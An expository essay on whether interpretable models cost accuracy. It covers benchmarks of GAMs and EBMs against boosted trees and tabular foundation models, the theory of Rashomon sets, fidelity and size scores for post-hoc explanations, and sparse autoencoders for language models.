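Leo Breiman argued in a 2001 essay, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which he had developed, got an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

According to Bertsimas and colleagues, Breiman gave data analysis two goals, predicting the outcome and learning how the inputs relate to it. He thought the more accurate model served both, because a simple model that predicts badly gives a clear but unreliable picture of the world. On this view, people should fit the most accurate model they can and then extract information from it, for example by shuffling one variable's values and measuring how much the error rises.

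Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, but limits the claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of previous arrests. Rudin argues that boosted trees and neural networks often do no better on such data than logistic regression or a short rule list, once the data is well prepared. People who can read a model also notice faulty records and missing features, and can fix them before training the next version, so interpretability may eventually raise accuracy. Benchmarks can't measure this benefit because their datasets are fixed.

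Breiman and Rudin disagree less than they seem to, because they are judging different models. Breiman gave a B for prediction to the single decision trees available in 2001, which algorithms grew one split at a time. Rudin is referring to the best available interpretable model, and EBMs and optimal sparse trees were developed after Breiman wrote.

Both sides also assume that some types of model are easier to understand than others. Andrew Bell and colleagues tested this assumption in *It's Just Not That Simple*, a 2022 study of two public policy problems. They gave people tasks such as anticipating a model's output and identifying its most important feature. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and the supposedly interpretable models were not easier to explain than the black boxes. If so, what a user gives up depends on the task and the audience, as Grote and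 Buchholz also argued in 2025.

### GAMs against standard models

Kruschel and colleagues compared GAMs with standard models on twenty datasets, using 68,500 training runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data. The word "strict" is important because a few datasets on which a GAM matches the best black box are enough to refute the claim that interpretable models always predict worse, but they do not show that the average loss is zero.

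Billa and colleagues covered far more datasets but left out black boxes, so their benchmark shows which interpretable models predict best, not how much accuracy they lose. They tested nine methods on 137 regression datasets, where the outcome is a number, and seven on 79 classification datasets, where it is yes or no. (Their total of 16 methods counts four of them twice, including EBM.)

In regression, EBM and symbolic regression did best, followed by IGANN and polynomial regression with LASSO. Nearest-neighbour models, decision trees and linear models did worse. The order also depended on the data. Linear models did badly when the relationship was far from linear, and all the methods did about equally well when a single feature was closely related to the outcome.

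In classification, EBM performed slightly better than the other methods and naive Bayes was clearly worst, but the rest had such similar results that Billa and colleagues could not rank them. They also trained a random forest to predict how well interpretable models would perform on a dataset from its properties. The forest explained 64% of the variation in performance for regression but only 28% for classification. It could usually predict which of two methods would do better in regression, but almost never in classification.

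The choice of model still matters in classification. On a typical dataset, the best method performed noticeably better than the worst, but different methods won on different datasets. Someone who wants an interpretable classifier therefore has to try several.

### EBM on the TabArena leaderboard

TabArena, which Erickson and colleagues launched in 2025, compares EBM with boosted trees and neural networks on 51 datasets. It rates models by Elo, with a random forest on default settings fixed at 1000. The table gives each model's best entry in three versions of the leaderboard. The first two come from *New LBs*, an update to the leaderboard's files by Lennart Purucker, one of its maintainers. The third comes from Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied the official leaderboard on 10 June 2026. LightGBM was the highest-rated boosted-tree model in all three.

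| Leaderboard | EBM | LightGBM | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch, 2025 | 1293 | 1526 | 1565 (RealMLP) |
| Late 2025 | 1280 | 1446 | 1622 (RealTabPFN-2.5) |
| June 2026 | 1272 | 1433 | 1673 (TabPFN-3) |

RealMLP is an ordinary neural network, trained from scratch on each dataset. RealTabPFN-2.5 and TabPFN-3 are tabular foundation models, which developers train once on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. A user then gives the model the labelled rows of a new dataset and the rows to predict, and it fills in the missing labels without further training.

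Foundation models have widened the gap between EBM and the best single model from 272 points to 401, so TabPFN-3 should beat EBM about 91% of the time. The gap between EBM and boosted trees fell from 234 points at launch to 161 in June 2026, when LightGBM should have beaten EBM about 72% of the time. Boosted trees have also fallen 240 points behind the foundation models.

The gap between EBM and LightGBM may have narrowed for reasons other than EBM catching up. Elo ratings can shift when new models join the leaderboard, and EBM's recorded training time more than doubled between the first two versions, which suggests that the maintainers ran it again.

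The best models have since pulled further ahead. In September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) put a new version, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, in first place. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives ratings from the end of October of 1957 for Kumo-Tabular, another foundation model, and 1411 for LightGBM. If EBM still trailed LightGBM by about 160 points, Kumo-Tabular would beat EBM about 98% of the time.

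Elo counts wins, not their size. TabArena also reports "improvability", the percentage by which the best method on each dataset would reduce a model's error. In late 2025 it averaged 5.0% for RealTabPFN-2.5, 11.6% for LightGBM, 15.3% for EBM and 31.4% for linear models. To get a sense of scale, suppose that the best method on some dataset has an AUROC of 0.900, which is an error of 0.100. These percentages would then correspond to the following scores:

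| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | 0.895 |
| LightGBM | 0.887 |
| EBM | 0.882 |
| Linear model | 0.854 |

In this example, EBM scores 0.005 lower than boosted trees and 0.013 lower than the foundation model. Both gaps are small next to the 0.138 gap between MEWS and eCARTv5. EBM nearly always scores lower than the newest models, but often by a margin that many users could accept.

EBM falls further behind on larger datasets and in regression than it does on average. On the 15 largest datasets in late 2025, the best version of boosted trees led it by 286 rating points, compared with 166 on all 51, although ratings based on 15 datasets are imprecise. The average ranks at launch imply that EBM came 19th of 45 entries on average in classification, while LightGBM came 11th. In regression, EBM came 27th or 28th and LightGBM came 9th.

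The EBM entry in these comparisons averages several tuned EBMs. For numerical outcomes, the averaged model is still a GAM, because averaging a feature's curves gives one curve, but it may contain more pairwise terms than any single EBM. The best entry without this averaging had a rating of 1241 in late 2025, 39 points below the averaged entry.

### New hospitals and very large tables

TabArena's random splits suit a hospital predicting outcomes for more of its own patients, but not one using a model built elsewhere. *Beyond IID* (Purucker et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets. Some of these datasets have "grouped" splits, which put all the rows from one source, such as a hospital, into either the training data or the test data.

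Three open-source foundation models did best on small datasets with random splits, but did worse than tuned boosted trees and ordinary neural networks on grouped data and on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows. In a statistical analysis of all the dataset properties, only grouping and size clearly hurt the foundation models. So the wide gap between EBM and foundation models on TabArena may not apply to a hospital that imports its model.

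None of the 11 models was a GAM, so the study has no figure for EBM. Only the linear models were simple enough to read. In the version of the benchmark that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, LightGBM leads linear models by 377 points in regression and 194 in classification, which correspond to win rates of about 90% and 75%. As in Billa and colleagues' results and on TabArena, restricting a model's form reduces accuracy more in regression than in classification.

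Linear models also did very well on a few classification datasets. Their average rank was slightly worse than that of tuned random forests, but their harmonic mean rank, which gives extra weight to rankings near the top, was better (16.6 compared with 22.0).

Newer foundation models have beaten the earlier result on the benchmark as a whole. By the end of October, Kumo-Tabular led the benchmark in both regression and classification, but these overall ratings don't show whether it also performs best on grouped data.

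### How a constraint can help or hurt

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Shai Ben-David and Daniel Roy explained in 2020 why requiring interpretability sometimes lowers accuracy and sometimes doesn't. Their paper, *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoids defining interpretability. It assumes that someone has decided which models count as interpretable, and that training picks whichever of these has the lowest error on the training data. The trained model's error on new data then has two parts:

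error = error of the best model in the class + extra error from choosing with limited data

Restricting the class of models either raises the error of the best available model or leaves it unchanged, since the best model overall may not be in the restricted class. But it usually reduces the error from overfitting, because with fewer models to choose from, there is less chance of picking one that fits the training data by luck.

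An invented example shows how the accuracy trade-off depends on the amount of data. Suppose the best interpretable model has an error of 14% and the best unrestricted model has an error of 12%. Training on n rows adds an error of 0.5/√n for the interpretable class and 2/√n for the unrestricted class.

| Training rows | Interpretable | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16.5% | 22.0% |
| 5,625 | 14.7% | 14.7% |
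| 40,000 | 14.3% | 13.0% |

The interpretable model is more accurate with 400 rows and less accurate with 40,000, so whether interpretability appears to reduce accuracy depends on the size of the datasets tested.

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) says that more complex models are not always more accurate. Another survey, *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), says they can be when the true relationship is complex, the data are spread widely over the possible values of each variable, and there are enough data to fit a complex model.

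The benchmark results partly fit this account. EBM trails boosted trees by more on the larger TabArena datasets. Billa and colleagues found that symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but fell behind on larger ones. Its formulas stayed short regardless of dataset size, and they suspect that its strong bias toward short formulas kept it from using the additional information.

Foundation models do best on small datasets, even though large networks would be expected to overfit there. This is probably because they don't learn each dataset from scratch. They have already learned from other tables which patterns are likely, and this limits overfitting without making the models interpretable. An interpretable model's resistance to overfitting is therefore less of an advantage than it was when the alternative was a large model trained only on 400 rows.

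### Sets of near-equally good models

Rudin and colleagues say in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021) that one might find it "absolutely magical" that simple and accurate models exist for so many real datasets. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr offer an explanation in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), starting from an observation in Breiman's essay.

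Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. For instance, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a linear regression. Several of the resulting models may have errors within 1% of the lowest, yet each implies that different variables matter. Breiman saw this as a reason to distrust any one simple model's explanation of the data. Semenova and colleagues use the same effect to argue that an accurate simple model probably exists.

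They define the *Rashomon set* as all the models in a class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class that belongs to this set. Suppose that the simple models are like a random sample of m models from a larger class with Rashomon ratio r. The chance that at least one of them is in the Rashomon set is then about

1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

If 1% of the models in the larger class are nearly as good as the best, and the 500 simple models are like a random draw from that class, the chance that at least one simple model is nearly as good is 99.3%. If only one model in 100,000 is that good, the chance falls to 0.5%.

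Simple models are not really a random sample, so Semenova and colleagues also give a version of the result that doesn't need this assumption. It requires every model in the larger class to have a simple model that makes similar predictions. If the Rashomon set is also wide enough, it will contain a simple model.

Researchers can rarely calculate the Rashomon ratio for a realistic class of models, because there are too many models to check. Semenova and colleagues found in experiments that different algorithms tended to perform similarly when the ratio was large. A practitioner can therefore try several algorithms, and if they all perform about equally well, it is probably worth looking for a simple model.

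Even then, the theory only implies that the model exists. Finding it can take a long search, as with GOSDT's optimal trees. The result also depends on the tolerance. A hospital that can't accept a loss of 0.01 AUROC has a smaller Rashomon set than one that can, so it is less likely to find a simple model that is good enough.

### Why noise favours simple models

Noise here means that the features don't fully determine the outcome. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and no model can predict both correctly. A simple calculation shows how noise brings models closer together. If a model would be right a share a of the time without noise, and chance then flips a share q of the outcomes, its accuracy becomes

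q + (1 − 2q)a

Suppose one model has an accuracy of 95% and another 90%. If random noise flips 20% of outcomes, their accuracies fall to 77% and 74%. If it flips 40%, they fall to 59% and 58%. The gap has then shrunk from five percentage points to one, so a one-point tolerance admits a model that was clearly worse without the noise.

Semenova, Rudin and two colleagues add a second mechanism in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models overfit more. Practitioners who compare models on validation data will notice this and switch to a simpler class of models. The Rashomon ratio, which is the share of models in a class that perform nearly as well as the best one, is higher in the simpler class.

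Restricting a model's form reduces accuracy less in classification than in regression, perhaps partly because a class label can carry much less information than a numerical outcome such as a house price. For example, a patient with a 20% risk of deterioration either deteriorates or doesn't, so even a perfect estimate of the risk leaves most of the uncertainty in place. The type of outcome is only a rough guide, though, because some numerical outcomes are very noisy and some categories are easy to predict.

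### When the signal is strong

Models that score almost equally on noisy data can differ more in accuracy when there is little noise. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two switches is on. A model with a pairwise term for the switches can predict the alarm perfectly. A GAM without pairwise terms can get at most three of the four combinations right, because the effect of each switch reverses when the other one changes. If the four combinations are equally common, even the best GAM loses 25 percentage points of accuracy. If noise flipped 40% of the outcomes at random, the model with the pairwise term would score 60% and the GAM 55%, and many users would accept the simpler model.

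Bicycle rentals, for example, peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days, but rise to a single broad peak around midday on days off. A GAM has only one curve for the hour of the day, so it averages the two patterns and matches neither. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses this example to introduce CALM, a model that can give a feature several curves and a simple rule for choosing between them. Here, CALM uses one curve for the hour on working days and another on days off.

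The usual alternative is to add pairwise terms. On the bicycle data, a reader who wants to know the effect of the hour must then combine one curve with seven two-dimensional surfaces. CALM achieved 83% of the pairwise terms' reduction in error, with two curves on one plot. Across 24 datasets, it never did worse than an ordinary GAM, and it matched or beat a boosted GAM with pairwise terms on more than half. It typically needed about eight more curves than a GAM. In a small study, 25 people answered questions more accurately from CALM's plots than from the surfaces.

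When the signal is strong, a particular readable form loses accuracy, but other readable forms may still work. A GAM loses some of its accuracy because it uses one curve per feature, and a better-suited form can recover that part if a few simple conditions describe the interactions. If the outcome depends on many features in combination, the model needs more curves or rules than anyone can read.

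### Raw pixels and text

Image tasks also have many models that perform almost equally well. Training the same network twice from different random starting points gives two sets of weights that differ almost everywhere but are about equally accurate. However, having many good models doesn't guarantee that one of them is simple.

A large Rashomon set does not guarantee an accurate sparse model for images, because simple models of pixels are not spread through the larger class of models. A sparse model might use the brightness of ten pixels. If a handwritten digit moves slightly to the right, all ten may change, although the digit is the same. A good classifier has to recognise a shape wherever it appears, and a model that uses only a few pixels can't do that. There is therefore no sparse pixel model near the Rashomon set, so the condition that every complex model has a simple one close by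 fails.

Similarly, a text model that only counts words can't distinguish "the food was good, not bad" from "the food was bad, not good", because both contain the same words. How much accuracy this loses depends on how much word order matters to the prediction. In Atrey and colleagues' comparison on Amazon reviews, logistic regression on word counts was only about four percentage points less accurate than BERT. Single words such as "broken" are strong clues to a rating, and customers who write similar reviews often give different numbers of stars, so even a model that interpreted every sentence correctly would make many errors.

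Rudin's claim applies to data with meaningful features, and for images someone has to create those features. If a radiologist records the diameter of a tumour and the sharpness of its edge, the data become tabular, and a short scorecard may predict well. If a neural network makes those measurements instead, staff can read the scorecard but not the model that supplies its inputs.

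## Scoring explanations of an existing model

When no readable model is accurate enough, as often happens with images and text, researchers can add a post-hoc explanation to an accurate model. The trade-off is then between the size of the explanation and its fidelity to the model.

### Fidelity of a surrogate

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, writes this trade-off as a formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain one prediction at a time. For an input x, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

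L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model to explain and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree. L is the local misfit:

L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over artificial inputs z, which LIME makes by removing random parts of x, such as words from a text. The weight πₓ(z) gets smaller as z becomes less similar to x, so g has to approximate f mainly near x and may be inaccurate elsewhere.

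In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models for g and set Ω to zero for up to K features and to infinity for more, which limits the number of features without penalizing each one. Raising K never worsens the best possible fit, so more faithful surrogates are usually larger.

Even a short explanation can reveal a problem that accuracy doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject but occurred almost only in the atheism posts.

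Researchers usually report a surrogate's fidelity as R², calculated with the model's predictions in place of the true outcomes. This is the share of the variation in those predictions that the surrogate reproduces.

For local surrogates, R² depends on which artificial inputs the method generates. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *s-LIME* that LIME's surrogate can degenerate if the neighbourhood is too small, although one might expect a linear model to fit better over a smaller region. A higher R² can also accompany a wrong explanation. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez used LIME on a decision tree whose rules they knew. With the original features, LIME ranked the right ones highest and had an R² of 0.13. When they overwrote three random features with a value far outside the normal range, R² rose to 0.39, but LIME counted some evidence for the prediction as evidence against it.

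Like accuracy, agreement rates can mislead when the important cases are rare. Suppose a hospital's model raises an alert for 60 of 1,000 patients. A short decision tree meant to explain the model raises an alert for 20 patients, including 15 of those 60. The tree misses 45 of the model's alerts and adds five of its own, so the two agree on 950 patients, or 95%. But the tree reproduces only a quarter of the model's alerts, which are the decisions that staff most need explained.

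### The size of an attribution

Many post-hoc methods produce an attribution, which scores each feature's contribution to one prediction. The simplest measure of an attribution's size is again the number of features, counting either those with a nonzero score or those the method keeps.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use entropy, which also reflects how much each feature contributes. They divide the absolute value of each score by the sum of all the absolute values to get the feature's share pᵢ, and then calculate

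H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is zero if one feature has the whole total. If d features have equal shares, it reaches its maximum of ln d.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, use the Gini index, which economists know as a measure of inequality. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, it is

G = 1 − 2 Σ pₖ (d − k + ½) / d

G is zero when all features have equal shares and approaches 1 when one feature has nearly the whole total, so a higher G means a sparser explanation.

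Two invented explanations of a model with ten features divide the total differently. The concentrated explanation assigns 91% to one feature and 1% to each of the other nine. The spread-out explanation assigns 25% to each of four features and nothing to the other six.

| Explanation | Features with a nonzero score | Entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 10 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Spread-out | 4 | 1.39 | 0.60 |

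The first entropy is −0.91 ln 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 ln 0.01, and the second is ln 4. The spread-out explanation has fewer features but is larger by the other two measures. If the software hid every share below 2%, the concentrated explanation would have only one feature and would be smaller by all three measures.

The Gini index also depends on features the reader never sees. Adding 90 features with a score of zero would raise the spread-out explanation's index from 0.60 to 0.96 but leave its entropy at 1.39. However, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that entropy may not match how people think of complexity.

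None of the three measures uses the model. An explanation that names one feature at random gets the best possible score on all of them, so a size score means little without a fidelity score. Improving one score can also worsen the other. Bhatt and colleagues show that the average of several explanations is no farther from the ideal explanation than the individual explanations are on average. But if one method gives all the attribution to the first of two features and another gives it all to the second, the average splits it equally, and entropy rises from zero to 0.69, the maximum for two features.

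Changing the model can also make explanations smaller. Chalasani and colleagues used adversarial training, which slightly alters each training example to provoke errors. The resulting image networks had much sparser attributions, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary test images. Because the model has changed, evaluators have to measure the performance gap again.

### Deleting the highest-ranked features

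Researchers can also test an explanation by replacing the features it ranks highest with a neutral value, such as grey for a pixel, and measuring how far the model's accuracy or its confidence in the prediction falls. A steep fall suggests that the model relied on those features. In a variant, they replace the lowest-ranked features first, and a small fall supports the explanation. Bhatt and colleagues remove random groups of features and check whether the change in the model's output correlates with the sum of the group's scores.

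However, deletion produces inputs unlike any the model has seen. The model never learned to treat grey as "unknown", so when parts of a photograph are greyed out, it may fail because the image is strange, regardless of which pixels are missing.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested how far replacing pixels lowers a network's accuracy because information is lost, and how far because the network was not trained on such images. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a standard network that classified 76.68% of the test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the images,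 and the original network failed mainly because it had not learned to classify images altered in this way.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. From every training and test image, they remove the share of pixels that an explanation method ranks highest. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy, repeating the training five times to average out chance. Lower accuracy indicates a better explanation method.

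The first check of the test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, deleting features in that order quickly reduced accuracy, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features had been deleted.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" compared explanation methods with a random choice of pixels on three image datasets. Three widely used methods did no better than random, and usually worse: the plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly; Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one; and Guided Backprop, a modified gradient. SmoothGrad, which averages the results for 15 noisy copies of an image, did not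 beat random either. But squaring the results before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random.

Retraining solves the problem of strange inputs, but it tests a new network rather than the one the explanation describes, and the new network can learn to use features that the original ignored. Suppose a hospital's model relies on systolic blood pressure, and diastolic pressure carries almost the same information. An explanation that names systolic pressure is correct, but a model retrained without systolic pressure can use diastolic pressure instead and lose hardly any accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend removing features in several stages, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant feature is gone.

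The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If an explanation correctly marks an object that is always on the left in one class and on the right in the other, the new network can tell the classes apart from the position of the hole. Accuracy then stays high, so a good explanation gets a bad score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on the shapes of the removed areas alone. It classified almost 80% of small photographs correctly, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

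Rong and colleagues therefore proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which replaces removed pixels with a weighted average of their neighbours and a little noise, making the outline of the removed area hard to detect. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave almost uncorrelated rankings of eight explanation methods (a rank correlation of −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings, so they dropped it, which cut the computing time by about 99%.

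ROAR and ROAD both seem to reward blurry explanations. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attributions without consulting the model or the image. This cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. A simpler experiment suggests why. When they removed 90% of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, a retrained network was still 62% accurate, but when they removed the same area as one random rectangle, accuracy was 5%. Removing scattered pixels leaves neighbouring pixels that show much the same thing, while removing a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

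This makes Hooker and colleagues' comparison harder to interpret. They noticed that the two successful kinds of method seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. Part of the advantage over random pixels may therefore come from the shape of the removed area, and random rectangles would have been a tougher comparison. As another remedy, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes deleting patches with masks that do not depend on the image or its class, so the masks' shape cannot reveal the class.

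### When the scores disagree

Different fidelity scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even without measurement error. Suppose a model starts from a risk of 0.1, adds 0.6 if a patient has a fast pulse, fast breathing or both, and adds 0.2 if the patient is over 80. The model gives a patient with all three a risk of 0.9. One explanation names the fast pulse and another names age.

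| Explanation | Risk with only this feature | Risk without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pulse | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Age over 80 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

*Sufficiency* is how far the risk falls when only the named feature remains, and *comprehensiveness* is how far it falls when only that feature is missing. The fast pulse scores better than age on sufficiency because it accounts for most of the risk by itself, but it scores worse on comprehensiveness because removing it does not change the risk while the patient is still breathing fast.

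*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals are possible between any two of three common scores. The third score, infidelity, is the mean squared error when the attribution is used to predict how random changes to the input change the output. The paper concludes that the choice of score needs to be justified by the explanation's purpose and is not a neutral technical decision. In the example, sufficiency suits a nurse who asks whether a fast pulse alone would make the model predict a high risk, while comprehensiveness suits one who asks whether the prediction would fall if the pulse slowed down.

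US lenders that refuse credit must send a notice listing the principal reasons. The case study examined one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons, and found that the law and the purpose of the notice support some of the procedure's choices but do not settle others.

The same conflict affects Shapley values, which give each feature its average contribution over all combinations of the other features. In the example, pulse and breathing get 0.3 each and age gets 0.2. Deleting pulse or breathing alone doesn't change the risk, but deleting age lowers it by 0.2. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) reports remove-and-retrain tests on tabular data, where the exact Shapley ranking did best in only one of the four settings in which it could be calculated. A method can therefore approximate Shapley values more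 accurately than another and still do worse on a deletion test.

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 17 scores to 13 explanation methods for models that read scanned documents, using eight datasets. Five of the fidelity scores, all based on deletion, correlated strongly with one another. Infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the others. Monotonicity was a yes-or-no score that was nearly always no, and infidelity was almost identical for most methods, so neither could separate good explanations from bad ones.

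Agreement among deletion scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores share the same weaknesses. Occlusion did best overall. It replaces one part of the document at a time with a neutral value and records the change in output. The deletion scores do much the same, and Saifullah and colleagues used the same neutral values for both, so occlusion may have scored best partly because it resembles the test. The researchers did choose the neutral values that disturbed the models least, which should reduce the problem of strange inputs.

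Size scores agreed less closely. Entropy, a sparseness score and a count of features correlated with one another at about 0.54 to 0.66. The effective complexity that Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez proposed barely correlated with them. This makes sense because effective complexity depends on the model's behaviour, while the other three depend only on the attribution.

*XAI-Units* (2025) notes that without known correct attributions, most such scores compare methods only roughly and cannot show how good any of them is. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) advises researchers to use several scores and report any disagreements between them. A random explanation is also a useful reference point. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) used one in *Finding the right XAI method* to score explanations of networks that predict the decade from a temperature map.

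Both comparisons suggest that an explanation can be both faithful and small. In Saifullah and colleagues' results, the model's own attention weights, occlusion and a similar deletion method were all among the top four for both fidelity and size. Bommer and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and two related methods did well on both, while plain gradients and their smoothed versions did worse on both. Someone choosing between attribution methods may therefore not have to give up fidelity to get a smaller explanation, although shortening the chosen explanation can still leave out features the model uses.

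## Replacing parts of a language model with sparse features

An attribution shows which inputs a prediction depends on, but not what the model computes between input and output. A language model stores its intermediate results as a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), which it updates at every layer. Reading the numbers one at a time reveals little, because a single number usually responds to many unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is that the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers by storing them as overlapping directions. The overlap causes little confusion because only a few concepts apply to any one token.

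### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites such a list, x, as a sum of a few learned directions out of many:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that direction for the token. Researchers call the directions features, although they are not input variables like age or heart rate. An SAE may have thousands or millions of features, but almost all the strengths are zero for any given token. For example, the token "Canada" might activate features for "country", "North America" and "starts with C" (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *Sparse but Wrong*).

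Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. In the older method, training minimises

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The second term pushes most strengths to zero, but it also shrinks the rest. If a single feature should have a strength of 1 and λ is 1, training minimises (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 0.5, so the SAE gives the feature half its correct strength. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reduces this shrinkage by computing separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is, and penalising only the first computation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each token, a design called TopK.

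The usual proxy for interpretability is L0, the average number of active features per token. Like the number of nonzero weights in a linear model, it counts the items a reader would have to look at.

### Splicing the reconstruction into the model

To measure performance, researchers run the language model on ordinary text, replace the list at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the later layers continue as usual. They then measure the model's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The increase in loss is the performance gap. Researchers often report it as a percentage:

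loss recovered = 1 − (spliced loss − original loss) / (zeroed loss − original loss)

The zeroed loss is the model's loss when every number in the list is set to zero. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the spliced loss is 3.2 and the zeroed loss is 10.0. The SAE then recovers 1 − 0.2/7.0, or about 97%.

The percentage is high mainly because zeroing the layer does so much damage. SAEs often work on the residual stream, which all layers read from and add to, so zeroing it erases everything the earlier layers computed. A model that guessed at random among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so a zeroed loss of 10.0 is close to guessing, and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. An SAE with a spliced loss of 3.7 would still recover 90%, even though an increase of 0.7 over the original loss means the model typically gives the correct token only half its former probability.

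Gao and colleagues therefore compare the spliced model with smaller language models. A model's loss falls fairly predictably as developers spend more computation on training it, so they can estimate how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the spliced model's loss. If every tenfold increase in computation lowered the loss by 0.2, inserting the SAE that recovers 97% in the example would raise the loss as much as a tenfold cut in computation. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual formula. But with the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computation.

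The second figure gives a better sense of how much the replacement worsens the model's performance, but calculating it requires knowing how loss depends on computation for that family of models. The figure also doesn't mean that the spliced model behaves like a smaller one, since the two could make different mistakes.

### The curve of L0 against fidelity

Allowing more active features usually improves the reconstruction, so researchers learn little about a training method from one SAE. They train several with different values of L0 and plot each one's L0 against its loss recovered or reconstruction error. If one method's curve is better than another's at every L0, they call the first method a Pareto improvement over the second.

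Rajamanoharan and colleagues made this argument for their Gated SAEs, which needed about half as many active features as older SAEs for similar fidelity. Gated SAEs take up to 50% more computation to train, so the researchers gave the older SAEs 50% more features to make the comparison fair. With fewer active features, the reader has less to look at, but in a small double-blind study, expert raters found individual features of both kinds similarly interpretable, and the results did not establish which kind was better.

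L0 also doesn't account for how many features the SAE has. Identifying one feature takes 15 bits if the SAE has 32,768 features and about 24 bits if it has 16 million. Identifying 32 active features therefore takes 480 bits in the first case and about 770 in the second, although L0 is the same. Gao and colleagues accordingly warn that it is unfair to compare the reconstruction errors of SAEs of different sizes.

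An SAE with unlimited features could store a separate feature for every activation vector the model might produce and activate only one per token. Its reconstruction would be perfect and its L0 would be 1, the best possible point on the curve, but it would have found no structure in the model.

### When the correct features score worse

Real SAEs are far from this extreme, but the curve can also mislead at ordinary sizes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features correctly. One with an L0 of 5 learned mixtures of features and had a squared error of 2.73. An SAE built from the 50 correct features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88, so choosing between these two by the curve would mean rejecting the one with the correct features.

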